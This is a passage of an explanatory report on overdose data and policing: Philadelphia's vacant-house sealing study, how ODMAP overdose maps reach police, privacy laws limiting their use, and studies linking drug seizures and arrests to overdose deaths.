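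The decline also makes it easy to credit a forecast with reductions it didn't cause. Rhode Island's overdose deaths fell by a quarter between 2022 and 2024, during the trial. A health department that had started using forecasts everywhere in 2022, without control towns, could have reported the same fall as a success.

It is hard to show that a service works even when outreach workers know who is at risk. Doran, Welch and colleagues (2026) ran a randomized trial of Relay, a program in which peer navigators, often people who have been through addiction, support patients they meet in the emergency department. They found no significant difference in later opioid-related events between Relay and the comparison care. Within a year, 24 participants (9.7%) had died, 17 of them from an overdose. With only about 250 participants, the trial could have missed a moderate benefit. These patients faced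 a far higher risk than the average resident of a flagged neighborhood, where hardly anyone will overdose and outreach workers first have to find the few people who need help.

### Changing the place itself

A city can also respond to an overdose hot spot without identifying anyone, for example by opening a supervised consumption site there, where staff watch over people as they use drugs. *Supervised consumption sites and population-level overdose mortality*, a review of research from 2016 to 2024, includes a comparison of Toronto neighborhoods in 2017 and 2019, before and after sites opened. The overdose death rate fell 67% within 500 meters of a site. Farther away it fell 24%, which could be due to chance.

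The reviewers rated the study's risk of bias as high, mainly because it did not account well for other differences between the neighborhoods. Timing is also a problem because cities tend to open such sites where deaths have recently been very high, and deaths often fall after a peak even without intervention. For the same reason, a health department that finds fewer deaths in its flagged neighborhoods six months later cannot tell from the drop alone whether its services helped.

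In the Philadelphia neighborhood with the city's highest rate of fatal overdoses, city crews instead boarded up the doors and windows of abandoned houses, removed trash and mowed grass on vacant lots, and lent residents equipment for community cleanups. *Neighborhood Environmental Interventions and Opioid Overdose Rates* (South, Seeburger and colleagues, 2026) studied 622 blocks where the city had acted and 1,045 comparison blocks from 2019 to 2021.

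South and colleagues did not simply compare treated blocks with untreated ones, which might have differed all along. Their model relates the number of overdoses $y_{jt}$ on block $j$ in week $t$ to the number of actions the city had taken there so far:

$$\log E(y_{jt}) = \beta_1 T_{jt} + \beta_2 L_{jt} + \beta_3 H_{jt} + \alpha_j + g(t)$$

$T$, $L$ and $H$ are the running totals of trash pickups, lot cleanups and sealed houses. $\alpha_j$ accounts for everything about a block that stays the same, such as its layout, and $g(t)$ accounts for trends that affect the whole neighborhood, such as a stronger drug supply. Each $\beta$ measures how overdoses on a block changed as the city did more there, compared with untouched blocks over the same weeks.

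| City's action | Number | Change in fatal overdoses (95% interval) | Change in nonfatal overdoses (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealing abandoned houses | 483 | −17.6% (−26.2 to −7.9) | −11.5% (−19.0 to −3.3) |
| Clearing vacant lots once | 855 | −4.9% (−12.5 to 3.3) | +11.7% (4.0 to 20.0) |
| Community trash pickups | 763 | +1.3% (−5.1 to 8.2) | −1.0% (−5.5 to 3.6) |
| All three together | 2,101 | −6.6% (−10.5 to −2.4) | 0.0% (−3.4 to 3.5) |

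Sealing houses was the only action followed by fewer overdoses of both kinds. South and colleagues think people who could no longer enter an empty house used drugs in the open, where someone could see them collapse and give naloxone. Similarly, members of the study's community advisory board thought sealing houses changed where people used drugs more than whether they used them.

Some of the overdoses may have moved elsewhere. South and colleagues found no significant change on untreated blocks next to treated ones, but they did not check beyond the neighborhood's edge. Someone who overdoses on a sidewalk half a mile away, with people around, is safer than someone alone in a derelict house. But a city that counted only overdoses on the original block would overestimate how many it had prevented.

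Nonfatal overdoses rose after the lot cleanups. Crews cleared each lot once and did not return to maintain it, and South and colleagues suggest that the cleaner lots may have been more comfortable places to use drugs. Their earlier work in Philadelphia found less gun violence around lots that crews maintained every two weeks.

South and colleagues estimate that the three actions together were associated with about 35 fewer deaths over the study. That estimate assumes an average of 15 fatal overdoses a month, but they counted 310 on the study blocks in three years, which is fewer than nine a month. At that lower rate, the same percentage reduction would be about 20 deaths.

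The city sealed houses and cleared lots after complaints or inspections, not at random, and its wider program was bringing treatment and other services into the same neighborhood. If outreach workers concentrated on the blocks where crews were sealing houses, some of the benefit could be due to the outreach. South and colleagues found that a block's overdoses in one week did not predict the city's actions there in the next, which makes it less likely that crews were reacting to spikes. The study also covers only one neighborhood, with few Black residents, although overdose deaths among Black Philadelphians rose by 87% between 2018 and 2022.

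Sealing a house involves no stops or arrests, and a city can find the building through a complaint or an inspection, without forecasting who will overdose. Sealing does displace anyone sleeping inside, so sending an outreach worker with the crew to offer shelter would probably reduce the harm. Researchers in Philadelphia have already randomly chosen which abandoned houses to repair in order to test the effect on violence. A city with more derelict houses than its crews can handle at once could test the effect on overdoses the same way, drawing lots to decide which flagged blocks to treat first.

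## How overdose maps reach the police, and the rules that limit their use

Outreach workers and forecasters need to know where people overdose. In the United States, much of that information passes through the Overdose Detection Mapping Application Program (ODMAP), a map that police can also view. ODMAP collects reports of suspected overdoses from agencies in every state, usually soon after the overdoses happen. The Washington/Baltimore High Intensity Drug Trafficking Area (HIDTA), a federally funded drug task force, launched ODMAP as a pilot in January 2017 and still runs it.

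Most of the task force's budget goes to enforcement. Washington/Baltimore HIDTA's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists $12.4 million for investigations and prosecutions in 2025, $2.4 million for treatment and under $0.5 million for prevention. About 400 agencies used ODMAP in May 2018. By March 2026 more than 5,500 had signed up, and the map had records of 3.45 million suspected overdoses. Only 1,490 agencies had submitted any, perhaps partly because many states now send records on behalf of local agencies.

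### From a patient report to a police map

Every ODMAP report must include the date and time, the location, whether the person died, and whether anyone gave naloxone, according to *Addressing the Overdose Epidemic in Near Real-Time through Collaboration and GIS*, a presentation by ODMAP's manager (Burrell, 2025). Users can add the person's age and gender, the suspected drug, and whether an ambulance took the person to a hospital. ODMAP does not collect names.

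An officer or paramedic can type a report into a phone or computer. Police who use Case Explorer, the task force's software for managing investigations, can fill in a longer form instead. In 29 states, a state computer system sends the reports automatically. Nashville's reports come from paramedics' electronic patient records, so completing a patient's chart there is enough to put a point on a map that police can see.

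Each agency that joins names an administrator, who decides which staff can open the National Map. Those staff see overdoses reported by every agency in the country, but only their approximate locations, because at the closest zoom one centimeter on the screen covers about 180 meters. Only the agency that submitted a report can see the exact spot, Burrell told WyoFile for *The Potentially Life-Saving Map That Most Can’t See*.

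Journalists, university researchers and the public have no access to ODMAP. Staff of a nonprofit outreach group can get access only if a government agency registers them, and a Wyoming harm reduction group did not know this was possible until WyoFile asked. When WyoFile requested the state's ODMAP records, Wyoming's criminal investigators refused because the records contained medical data, and then refused to release redacted copies. A detective with an account can therefore see overdose patterns that may be unavailable to people handing out naloxone in the same town.

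ODMAP also emails subscribers a spike alert when overdoses in a county or other chosen area reach a set threshold within 24 hours. It had sent 74,806 of these alerts by the time of the 2025 annual report. The alerts can help even people who never see the map. Burrell recalls one in Virginia that prompted health officials and police to write a Facebook post warning of a lethal batch and explaining where to get naloxone. The local health department ran out of naloxone that weekend.

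The speed makes the data somewhat less accurate. A report entered more than 24 hours after the overdose cannot trigger an alert. When a patient reaches a hospital without an ambulance, Washington/Baltimore HIDTA's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2021) instructs staff to enter the hospital's own address, which protects the patient but can make the hospital look like a hot spot. Two agencies may also report the same overdose. ODMAP warns users about any existing report within 285 feet and an hour of the new one, but users must decide whether it is a duplicate.

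ODMAP mostly shows where overdoses have already happened, but in July 2025 Burrell listed county-level predictive analytics and forecasting among its planned features. County forecasts are too coarse to send a patrol to a particular street, though the overdose locations already on the map are precise enough for that.

### How police use overdose data

The best-known example of police using the map comes from Berkeley County, West Virginia. Police there focused on a small area because nearly 20% of the county's overdoses had happened at a single location, according to *ODMAP* (2018), a practitioner's account from the National Institute of Justice, the Justice Department's research arm. The account does not specify what police did there or whether overdoses fell afterward. It also suggests that departments use the map to decide where to send undercover officers. The institute labels the series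 that includes this account as practical experience rather than research.

According to the same account, ODMAP helped police in Anne Arundel County, Maryland, during a two-year investigation of a group that supplied heroin and fentanyl. Police arrested five of its leaders and linked at least 87 overdoses to the group. The map can support investigations of suppliers like this one, but it can also support stopping people on a street with many overdoses, which is quite different.

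Police can also use overdose reports directly in investigations. The longer form in Case Explorer lets officers record details about the people involved and open a case. In its 2021 guide, the task force tells police that combining ODMAP with Case Explorer has linked overdoses to trafficking organizations. In 2025 the task force also helped build a national system that searches for matching people, phones, vehicles and locations in Case Explorer and another police intelligence network. The annual report does not list overdose reports among the records compared, but a name that an officer enters in a case file may be shared much more widely than a location on the map.

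Some programs combine health work and police work so closely that the two are hard to tell apart. When ODMAP shows a cluster in Nashville, the city can send a team that pairs police officers with paramedics, behavioral health workers or people in recovery. The annual report describes these teams as "both responders and intelligence gatherers." A person who talks to the team about the local drug supply may not know whether they are helping with the health response or with intelligence gathering.

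Researchers have studied how agencies use ODMAP mainly by interviewing them. Allen and Cohen-Serrins (2024), in *ODMAP*, found that sharing data helped health and public safety agencies work together, but that the two had different privacy standards and wanted clearer guidance. Delcher, Horne and colleagues (2023), in *Overdose detection mapping application program expansion evaluation*, studied 11 agencies in five states that had federal money to expand ODMAP. The researchers identified 12 factors that affected progress, including partnerships between agencies, support from leaders and the burden of entering data. Interviews like these can show why an agency adopts the map, but not whether the map prevents overdoses or increases arrests.

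CINA, a research center at George Mason University funded by the Department of Homeland Security, developed the Criminal Predictive Analytic Platform to predict where opioid abuse will emerge. Its intended users include investigators and police. The researchers matched past opioid deaths in each area with many public datasets from the same period, then trained a model to predict future death rates from current versions of those datasets. They displayed the results on an interactive map and demonstrated the platform to several parts of the department.

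The platform predicts deaths rather than drug arrests, so its target depends less on where police patrol. This makes it closer to PROVIDENT than to the Chicago model of drug crime, but it differs from PROVIDENT mainly in who receives the forecast. CINA's description includes no capture rate, no comparison with a list of past deaths and no limits on what police may do with the map. It reports only demonstrations, so there is no evidence that a police department has acted on the forecasts.

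### Which rules bar enforcement

Most of the rules on access to overdose data and its use protect names or keep outsiders from seeing the data, and few stop police from using a map to decide where to make arrests.

| Rule | What it protects | Does it bar police from using overdose locations for enforcement? |
|---|---|---|
| HIPAA Privacy Rule | Identifiable records held by insurers and health providers | No |
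| ODMAP zoom limit | Exact locations | No |
| ODMAP agreement (2021 version) | The map, from people without permission to see it | No |
| Maryland law | Reports from ambulance crews | Yes, in criminal investigations and prosecutions |
| Illinois law | Reports from ambulance crews about the person they treated | Only in cases against that person |
| Good Samaritan laws | Callers and overdose victims, from some possession charges | No |
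| PROVIDENT user agreement | Neighborhood forecasts | Yes, because users promise not to share them with police |

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) is the main federal law on medical privacy. Its Privacy Rule limits what insurers, claims processors and most health care providers may disclose about an identifiable patient. The rule does not cover police, so if an officer at an overdose learns the person's name from a friend, HIPAA does not restrict what the officer does with it, although state law might.

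HIPAA covers ambulance services that bill for care and hospital emergency departments. It is less clear whether their ODMAP reports count as identifiable. A provider can make a record anonymous by removing 18 kinds of detail, including any location smaller than a state. The Legislative Analysis and Public Policy Association's *ODMAP and Protected Health Information Under HIPAA* (2022) finds that location is the only one of the 18 in ODMAP. But the association's own list also includes any date more specific than the year, and every ODMAP report has a date and time. On a rural road with three houses, the date and an approximate location could let a neighbor work out who overdosed.

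Ambulance services therefore need a legal reason to share these reports. HIPAA lets them disclose information without the patient's consent when a state law requires it, when a public health authority needs it, or when it could prevent a serious threat to someone's safety. Attorneys general in Maryland, South Carolina and Nevada have all concluded that ambulance services may report to ODMAP. Maryland's attorney general reasoned in 2017 that police can count as a public health authority, partly because officers carry naloxone. But he assumed that police would use the data to plan overdose response and treatment, not to investigate crime at a specific location.

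HIPAA also allows some disclosures for law enforcement, including an ambulance crew's report of a crime it comes across in an emergency. Some police departments treat every overdose as a crime scene, and the association suggests that an ambulance crew's ODMAP report there could amount to telling police about a crime. The White House drug policy office funded the association's guidance, and the association has drafted a model law that would make ODMAP reporting mandatory, so it is not neutral. Even so, it advises agencies to state in their agreements that nobody may use ODMAP access to investigate or prosecute.

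The task force's documents from 2021 did not include that ban. Washington/Baltimore HIDTA's *Participation Agreement for Overdose Detection Mapping Application Program (ODMAP)* lets the task force combine overdose reports with its other databases and create "law enforcement products." The accompanying rules, Washington/Baltimore HIDTA's *Overdose Detection Mapping Application Program (ODMAP) Operating Policies and Procedures*, describe ODMAP as a mapping tool, not an intelligence database. They allow access for both criminal justice and public health work, but require users to use the map only for its intended purposes. Those purposes include helping public safety agencies respond to an overdose spike, which could reasonably cover a drug investigation.

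Each agency monitors its own users, and the task force may remove anyone who breaks the rules. The task force revised the policies in September 2022. The association gave its advice two months later, which suggests that the new version still had no clear ban.

### State laws that go further

Maryland has one of the clearer limits on police use of overdose reports. A 2018 law authorized ambulance crews and police to report overdoses to ODMAP and barred the use of ambulance reports in criminal investigations or prosecutions. The Maryland General Assembly's *Health Records and Reporting of Overdoses* (2022) also barred police from obtaining those reports as part of an investigation or prosecution, even by subpoena, warrant or court order. Police also may not publish the exact address of an overdose without a valid safety reason, according to the Maryland Department of Legislative Services' *Fiscal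 and Policy Note* (2022).

These protections do not cover reports that police enter themselves. If a paramedic is the first to treat one overdose and an officer is the first to treat another on the same block, only the paramedic's report is off limits to investigators. The law also does not clearly cover a commander who uses the map to decide where to send patrols, because the commander is not yet investigating anyone.

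Before 2025, Illinois law barred police from using an ambulance crew's overdose report to investigate or prosecute the treated person for opioid use, as FindLaw's *Opioid overdose reporting* shows. Illinois strengthened the law that year, and the Illinois General Assembly's *210 ILCS 50/3.233* now also bars police from using the report to visit the person at home to check on their welfare, or to look for warrants for their arrest. The state health department must report misuse to ODMAP or whichever similar system is involved.

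The Illinois law still protects only the person treated. Police could use the same report to investigate a friend who shared the drugs, who may be the only person there to call for help. Good Samaritan laws are meant to reassure callers, but they also have gaps. New York's law protects the caller and the person who overdosed from charges for possessing most drugs. Illinois's Good Samaritan law covers possession of small amounts, such as less than three grams of heroin. If the person dies, prosecutors there can still charge whoever supplied the drugs with drug-induced homicide, according to the Illinois Department of Public Health's *Opioid Overdose Response*. Wyoming had no Good Samaritan law for overdoses when WyoFile reported on the state in 2023.

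Rhode Island's PROVIDENT forecasts have the strictest protection of all, with a password and a promise from users not to share them with police. But the state was also one of eight that received federal grants in 2019 to put overdose reports on ODMAP statewide. In Rhode Island, simple rankings by past deaths or by ambulance responses captured most of the deaths that the full models did. If police can see the ODMAP reports, a police analyst could therefore get most of the benefit of a forecast by counting recent overdoses on the map. To keep overdose prediction out of drug enforcement, a state would have to limit the use of the reports as well as the forecast.

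### The case for involving police

Police often reach an overdose before anyone else with naloxone. *Naloxone administration by law enforcement officers in New York State (2015–2020)* (Pourtaher, Payne and colleagues, 2022) analyzed 9,133 reports from officers who had given naloxone. Officers arrived before the ambulance in 85.9% of these cases, by an average of six minutes. Someone who has stopped breathing can suffer brain damage or die in that time. The officers seem to have used naloxone appropriately, since 94.7% of the people they treated were breathing slowly or not at all.

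Officers reported that 87.4% of the people survived, but some would have survived without naloxone, and in more than a third of cases someone else gave it too, so the figure does not measure how many people the officers saved. The 85.9% is probably higher than the share for all overdoses, because an officer who arrives after the paramedics has less reason to give naloxone and file a report. Police also accounted for only 8.9% of the naloxone uses reported to the state in 2020, compared with 80% for ambulance crews. Bystanders accounted for 10.2%, an undercount because they do not have to report.

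Officers can give naloxone without an overdose map, either when a dispatcher sends them to an emergency or when they come across an overdose on patrol. A map might help a department decide which cars need extra naloxone, but having officers carry it at all helps much more.

Police records can also help health workers find people after an overdose. In Erie County, New York, a health department employee watches ODMAP for new points, asks the police for the incident report, and gives it to a peer specialist, who calls the person within one to three days. Of 54 people followed for 90 days, 30 were connected to care and six had refused treatment. This is promising for a group at very high risk, but there was no comparison group, so it is unclear how many would have found care anyway. The randomized trial of Relay, a similar peer program, found no significant benefit.

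Health agencies also rely on police for data. In Cayuga County, New York, two local police agencies and the state police supply the overdose reports behind a public health dashboard, according to *Data Dashboard Acceptability, Use, and Perceived Effectiveness in Disseminating Local Overdose Data*. *How post overdose response efforts can address social determinants of health* describes New York teams that often find people through police records of nonfatal overdoses and then offer harm reduction. A rule that banned sharing in both directions would cut off this help along with enforcement. Maryland's approach is better targeted because it allows sharing but restricts what investigators can do with the information.

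### Fear of calling 911

Every part of this system depends on someone calling for help. *Post-overdose interventions triggered by calling 911* warns that follow-up programs assume people will call, despite considerable evidence that people who use drugs are reluctant to. Most people who use drugs have probably never heard of ODMAP, so the map may deter few calls, but a police visit after an overdose is much more noticeable. In Broome County, New York, an intelligence center finds overdose victims through ODMAP, and peer advocates visit them with police or district attorney's investigators. Even if the visit is only to offer treatment, the person visited may tell friends that calling 911 brought an investigator to the door.

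A small drop in 911 calls can cancel the benefit of a faster response. Suppose that 100 people overdose and witnesses call 911 for 60 of them. If 8% of those 60 die, compared with 20% of the other 40, there are about 13 deaths. If police with naloxone cut the death rate in the first group from 8% to 6%, they save about one life. But if fear of police also reduces the calls from 60 to 51, deaths return to about 13. These rates are invented, and the break-even point depends on them, particularly on the death rate when nobody calls. Where many bystanders have their own naloxone, a missed call leads to fewer deaths.

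The size of the deterrent effect is the main thing missing from this comparison. New York's reports cover only overdoses that police attended, so they can't show how many people didn't call because they expected police to come. Surveys can ask people whether they would call, but answers about a hypothetical emergency may not match what they do. A better test would be for a county to replace officers with health workers on follow-up visits in some randomly chosen areas, then compare 911 calls and overdose deaths between those areas and the rest. Deaths matter because a rise in calls alone could mean either that more people were asking for help or that more people were overdosing.

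## What drug enforcement does to overdose risk

Police can respond to a cluster of overdoses on a map by arresting sellers and seizing their drugs. Some researchers suspect that this increases deaths for the next few weeks, because people who relied on the arrested seller still need opioids and have to buy them somewhere else. Many people expect it to save lives, because no one can take the seized drugs.

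### How losing a seller could lead to an overdose

Ray, Korzeniewski and colleagues (2023), in *Spatiotemporal Analysis Exploring the Effect of Law Enforcement Drug Market Disruptions*, describe how they think arrests raise overdose risk. Someone who buys from the same seller every day learns roughly how strong the product is. After the seller is arrested, the buyer starts to go into withdrawal and looks for another seller, whose fentanyl may be much stronger. If the search takes several days, the buyer's tolerance also falls, as it does in jail.

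According to the National Criminal Justice Association, co-author Brandon del Pozo, a former police chief of Burlington, Vermont, adds that people in withdrawal take more risks. They may use alone, in a hurry, or without testing a small amount first. People who use cocaine or methamphetamine face a different danger, because a new seller's product may contain fentanyl and they have no tolerance to it.

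An unfamiliar product can kill on the day of the arrest, while tolerance takes days to fade. If the theory is right, overdoses should rise quickly near the site of a seizure, and the increase should shrink as people get to know their new sellers.

The federal government accepts that enforcement can raise overdose risk when it cuts off prescription drugs. CDC set up its Opioid Rapid Response Program to get patients into treatment quickly when enforcement closes a pain clinic or stops a doctor from prescribing. No comparable program covers people whose street dealer is arrested.

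### Indianapolis and the Knox test

Ray and colleagues tested the theory in Marion County, Indiana, which contains Indianapolis and has nearly a million residents. They used police property-room records from 2020 and 2021, which gave the date and address of 2,110 seizures of suspected opioids and 3,039 of stimulants. They compared these with 1,171 overdose deaths and 12,590 ambulance calls for nonfatal overdoses.

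They used the Knox test, which epidemiologists developed to detect whether cases of a disease cluster in both space and time. The test looks at every possible pair of one seizure and one overdose, and counts the pairs that are close together on both measures:

$$\kappa = \sum_{i,j} \mathbf{1}\{\,\lVert x_i - x_j\rVert < \delta,\ |t_i - t_j| < \tau\,\}$$

Here $x_i$ and $t_i$ are the place and time of seizure $i$, and $x_j$ and $t_j$ are those of overdose $j$. The term in the sum is 1 if the two are less than $\delta$ meters and $\tau$ days apart, and 0 otherwise. For example, a seizure on Monday and a death 200 meters away on Thursday count as a pair when $\delta$ is 500 and $\tau$ is 7, but not when $\delta$ is 100.

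Some pairs of seizures and overdoses will occur by chance, especially in neighborhoods with many of both. To estimate how many, Ray and colleagues shuffled the seizure dates 200 times, leaving the locations and overdoses unchanged, and recounted the pairs each time. Shuffling preserves the places where police usually seize drugs and the months when they seize the most, so a neighborhood that is always dangerous or a summer that is bad across the whole city can't produce an excess of pairs by itself.

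Ray and colleagues report that opioid seizures and overdoses occurred close together more often than in shuffled data. Within 7 days and 500 meters of an opioid seizure, there were twice as many fatal overdoses as expected. Within 21 days and the same distance, there were 23.6 deaths per 100 seizures, compared with 18.0 to 22.7 in the shuffled data.

The two results are hard to reconcile. If chance produces about 20 deaths per 100 seizures in 21 days, it should produce about 7 in the first 7 days. Doubling that gives 14, which leaves only about 10 deaths for the remaining two weeks, when chance should produce 13 or 14. The doubling may apply only within 100 meters of the seizure, the distance given in *Missed opportunities*, a study of news coverage of drug seizures. If so, the increase is large near the seizure and fairly small across the wider neighborhood.

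The range from the shuffled data may also be too narrow. The property room logs each item separately, so a raid that turns up four bags of powder counts as four seizures. Shuffling appears to have scattered those four bags across different dates, which smooths out the shuffled counts and makes 23.6 look more unusual than it is. The figure of 23.6 per 100 seizures also counts pairs of deaths and seizures rather than people, so one death near five seizures counts five times.

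The formula counts an overdose the day before a seizure the same as one the day after, so Ray and colleagues also subtracted the pairs in which the overdose came first from those in which the seizure came first. After opioid seizures, deaths and ambulance crews' use of naloxone rose by more than chance would explain. Nonfatal overdoses did so only within 100 meters and 7 days. Stimulant seizures were followed by little change, except that deaths rose within 100 meters and 7 days and nonfatal overdoses were lower than expected within 250 meters and 14 days.

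### Seizures in San Francisco

*Law Enforcement Drug Seizures and Opioid-Involved Overdose Mortality* (Kral, Humphrey and colleagues, 2025) covers San Francisco from January 2020 to August 2023, when enforcement was increasing. The mayor declared an emergency in the Tenderloin neighborhood in December 2021, and the state sent highway patrol officers and National Guard personnel to help break up drug markets in 2023. The study includes 2,653 seizures that involved a charge for selling drugs and 1,833 deaths that involved an opioid. About 39% of the deaths occurred near a recent seizure.

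Their model borrows from the study of epidemics. It divides the risk of an overdose at time $t$ and place $s$ into a background rate and a part that earlier overdoses contribute:

$$\lambda(t,s) = \nu(t,s) + \sum_{j} \eta_j\, f(s-s_j)\, g(t-t_j)$$

The background rate $\nu$ depends on population density, neighborhood deprivation, the year and whether the city was under COVID-19 lockdown. Each recent overdose $j$ adds risk nearby, and that risk falls with distance and time according to $f$ and $g$. The parameter $\eta_j$ sets how much risk overdose $j$ adds, and it can depend on whether police had seized drugs near that overdose shortly before it happened.

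The risk ratios below show how much a nearby seizure multiplied $\eta_j$. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference.

| Distance from seizure | Within 1 day | Within 2 days | Within 3 days | Within 7 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 1.74 (1.06–2.83) | 1.55 (1.09–2.21) | 1.45 (1.08–1.93) | 1.27 (1.11–1.46) |
| 250 m | 1.39 (1.15–1.68) | 1.36 (1.24–1.49) | 1.30 (1.20–1.39) | 1.18 (1.14–1.22) |
| 500 m | 1.29 (1.20–1.39) | 1.24 (1.19–1.30) | 1.20 (1.16–1.24) | 1.12 (1.10–1.14) |

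The first figure means a 74% increase only in the part of the risk that follows from earlier overdoses, not in all deaths the day after a seizure. Suppose that each death is normally followed by an average of 0.05 further deaths within 100 meters the next day. With a seizure nearby, that would rise to 0.087, or roughly one extra death for every 27 deaths that had a seizure nearby. The 0.05 is invented to show how a large ratio can go with few extra deaths.

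The ratios shrink with time and distance, which Kral and colleagues take as support for their theory. Some of this decline could come from the way the model counts seizures. The same group's earlier model of Indianapolis used the number of seizures near each overdose. If the San Francisco model does too, a wider circle or a longer period will contain more seizures, and each will account for less of the increase. The high ratio on the first day does fit the idea of an unfamiliar product, and fits falling tolerance less well.

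Results for deaths involving fentanyl were similar at 250 and 500 meters. At 100 meters, they were not statistically significant, and there were too few deaths to estimate a ratio for the first day.

*Overdose as a complex contagion*, by Humphrey, Schwab and colleagues, had already applied this kind of model to 6,442 nonfatal overdoses in Indianapolis. The ratio was 2.62 within 250 meters and 3 days of an opioid seizure, falling to 1.83 within 14 days. The model counts only seizures that came before an overdose, so it accounts for the order of events more directly than the Knox test. However, it handles dangerous places less well. If the Tenderloin has more deaths every week than its poverty and density predict, the model may attribute the excess to earlier deaths. Police also make many seizures in such places, so seizures could appear to strengthen this effect when the real cause is a busy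 drug market.

The two methods therefore have different weaknesses, and their agreement is better evidence than either result alone. But the studies aren't independent replications, because researchers at RTI International, a nonprofit institute, led all three and Bradley Ray is an author of each. Ray told the criminal justice association in 2023 that RTI was repeating the work in other large cities.

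### Arrests in Chicago and a felony law in Colorado

*Arrests and the Opioid Epidemic* (Evans, Graif and Newell, 2025) compared each of Chicago's 77 community areas with itself from year to year between 2016 and 2019, which removes the effect of differences between areas that don't change over time. The study adjusted for crime and homelessness and analyzed arrests for possession separately from arrests for making or selling drugs.

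The table shows how overdoses changed, in standard deviations, when arrests rose by one standard deviation. The last column shows how overdoses in an area changed when arrests rose in bordering areas.

| Type of arrest | Ambulance-recorded overdoses, same area | Deaths, same area | Ambulance-recorded overdoses, arrests next door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heroin possession | +0.36 | No clear change | +1.64 |
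| Heroin sale | +0.66 | No clear change | +0.60 |
| Synthetic opioid possession | +0.13 | +0.14 | +0.21 |
| Synthetic opioid sale | −0.12 | No clear change | No clear change |

Three of the four types of arrest were associated with more ambulance-attended overdoses, but only one was associated with more deaths. Evans and colleagues suggest that ambulance crews often reverse the additional overdoses with naloxone. Having more officers on the street may also lead to more people being found after they collapse and more ambulance calls, so that recorded overdoses rise faster than actual overdoses.

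The exception is arrests for selling synthetic opioids, which were associated with fewer ambulance-recorded overdoses in the same area. Supporters of enforcement would predict this result, and it concerns the deadliest drugs. These arrests were rare, though, at about 2.5 per 100,000 residents a year. Chicago police also seem to have recorded a lot of fentanyl as heroin, which makes the two categories hard to separate.

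Evans and colleagues also looked at areas connected by commuting, where the pattern for synthetic sales reversed, and more of these arrests in connected areas were associated with more deaths locally. Some of the commuting results are too large to take literally. For example, an increase of one standard deviation in heroin possession arrests in connected areas was associated with an increase of four standard deviations in deaths. An average across several areas probably changes little from year to year, so the estimate describes an increase much larger than any the city saw.

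The annual data also leave the order of events unclear. If overdoses rise in March and police respond with arrests in June, the two will appear together in that year's figures even if the arrests had no effect.

In July 2022, Colorado raised possession of between 1 and 4 grams of any drug mixture containing fentanyl from a misdemeanor to a felony, with up to 180 days in jail. Jurecka, Adams and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of a Statewide Fentanyl Possession Law and Opioid-Related Overdose Deaths*, forecast monthly opioid deaths from the trend before the law and compared the forecast with actual deaths up to November 2023. Overall deaths did not differ significantly from the forecast, which is evidence against both a large benefit and a large harm.

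Deaths among Black residents were higher than forecast in four of the months after the law took effect. The most extreme was October 2022, with 8.76 deaths per 100,000 Black adults (about 18 deaths) against a forecast of 3.79 (about 8). Jurecka and colleagues do not attribute the excess deaths to the law, because deaths among Black people were rising in many states without such a law, the study had no comparison state, and the researchers had no data on fentanyl arrests. The law also expanded harm reduction and required jails to offer medication for opioid use disorder, mostly from February 2023, which could have offset some harm.

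### Could a dangerous supply explain both?

If a strong batch of fentanyl reaches a neighborhood, more people will die there and police will probably seize more fentanyl. Seizures and deaths would then rise together even if neither caused the other.

Zibbell, Aldridge and colleagues (2019) found this pattern across Ohio. In *Association of Law Enforcement Seizures of Heroin, Fentanyl, and Carfentanil*, they compared monthly opioid deaths from 2014 to 2017 with the drugs that state crime laboratories had tested. Each additional fentanyl seizure in a month was associated with 0.58 more deaths, and each additional seizure of carfentanil, a much stronger relative of fentanyl, with 0.34 more. Heroin seizures were not significantly associated with deaths once the model included fentanyl and carfentanil seizures.

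That last result helps to separate the explanations. People who depend on heroin also go into withdrawal when they lose a seller, so if disruption drove the monthly totals, heroin seizures should have mattered too. The seizures more likely reflected how much fentanyl was in circulation, and Zibbell and colleagues recommend using laboratory data as an indicator of this. Khezri, Rouhani and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *Proportion of fentanyl reports in illicit drug seizures*. States where fentanyl made up more of the seized drugs had more emergency visits for opioid and cocaine overdoses, but not for heroin overdoses.

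The Indianapolis and San Francisco results are harder to explain by a dangerous batch of drugs. A batch sold across a city would raise deaths throughout it, and the Indianapolis analysis allows for citywide changes by shuffling the dates. A batch sold on one corner could still produce a local cluster, but deaths should then also rise before the police arrive and fall once they have seized it. Ray and colleagues instead found more deaths after opioid seizures than before them.

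This test doesn't rule out one version of the supply explanation. Police might go after a seller just as a new product starts to spread, when most of the deaths would come later whatever they did. They might also act on a tip about a strong batch. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether police were targeting areas at higher risk. The question remains open because nobody has assigned seizures at random, and departments are unlikely to let researchers do so.

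The Ohio data also help explain why changing sellers is dangerous. In 2017, 52% of heroin seizures of a gram or less contained fentanyl or carfentanil, compared with 11% of those above 30 grams. This suggests that much of the mixing happened near the retail end of the supply chain, so two sellers who bought from the same wholesaler could have sold very different products.

On this evidence, a drug seizure probably raises overdose risk within a block or two for a few days, but nobody has measured the increase well. The evidence is weaker for whole neighborhoods and for stimulant seizures. It also comes from only a few cities, so the findings may not apply elsewhere. For example, Indiana's Good Samaritan law protects someone who gives naloxone but not the person who overdosed, so fear of calling 911 may make seizures more deadly there than in other places.

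### What trials of hot-spot policing measured

The experimental evidence for hot-spot policing is much stronger than the experimental evidence against drug seizures. Hot-spot policing concentrates officers on the few blocks where crime is most frequent, and researchers have tested it in many randomized trials. Braga and Weisburd (2020) write that little disagreement remains about whether it reduces crime, but they describe a debate about how much, since the main review calls the average effect small.

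The College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, reports from the same evidence that crime, including drug offenses and violence, fell in the treated areas and tended to fall slightly in surrounding areas. Only one study found that a significant amount of crime had moved to nearby areas. Randomized trials found smaller effects than other designs did, but still significant ones.

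These trials measured crime, so they can't show what happened to overdoses. Crime could fall on a street while overdoses rise. If officers stand on a corner where people sell drugs, fights and robberies may decrease, but buyers may go to an unfamiliar seller or use in an empty building where nobody will find them. A resident who asks for patrols because of shootings may be right that patrols would reduce them, even if the patrols also make heroin use more dangerous.

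Officers can also patrol a hot spot without seizing anything. In the theory behind the Indianapolis study, the harm comes from people losing their supply, so a patrol that deters violence but makes few drug arrests might avoid most of it. None of the studies above tested that directly.

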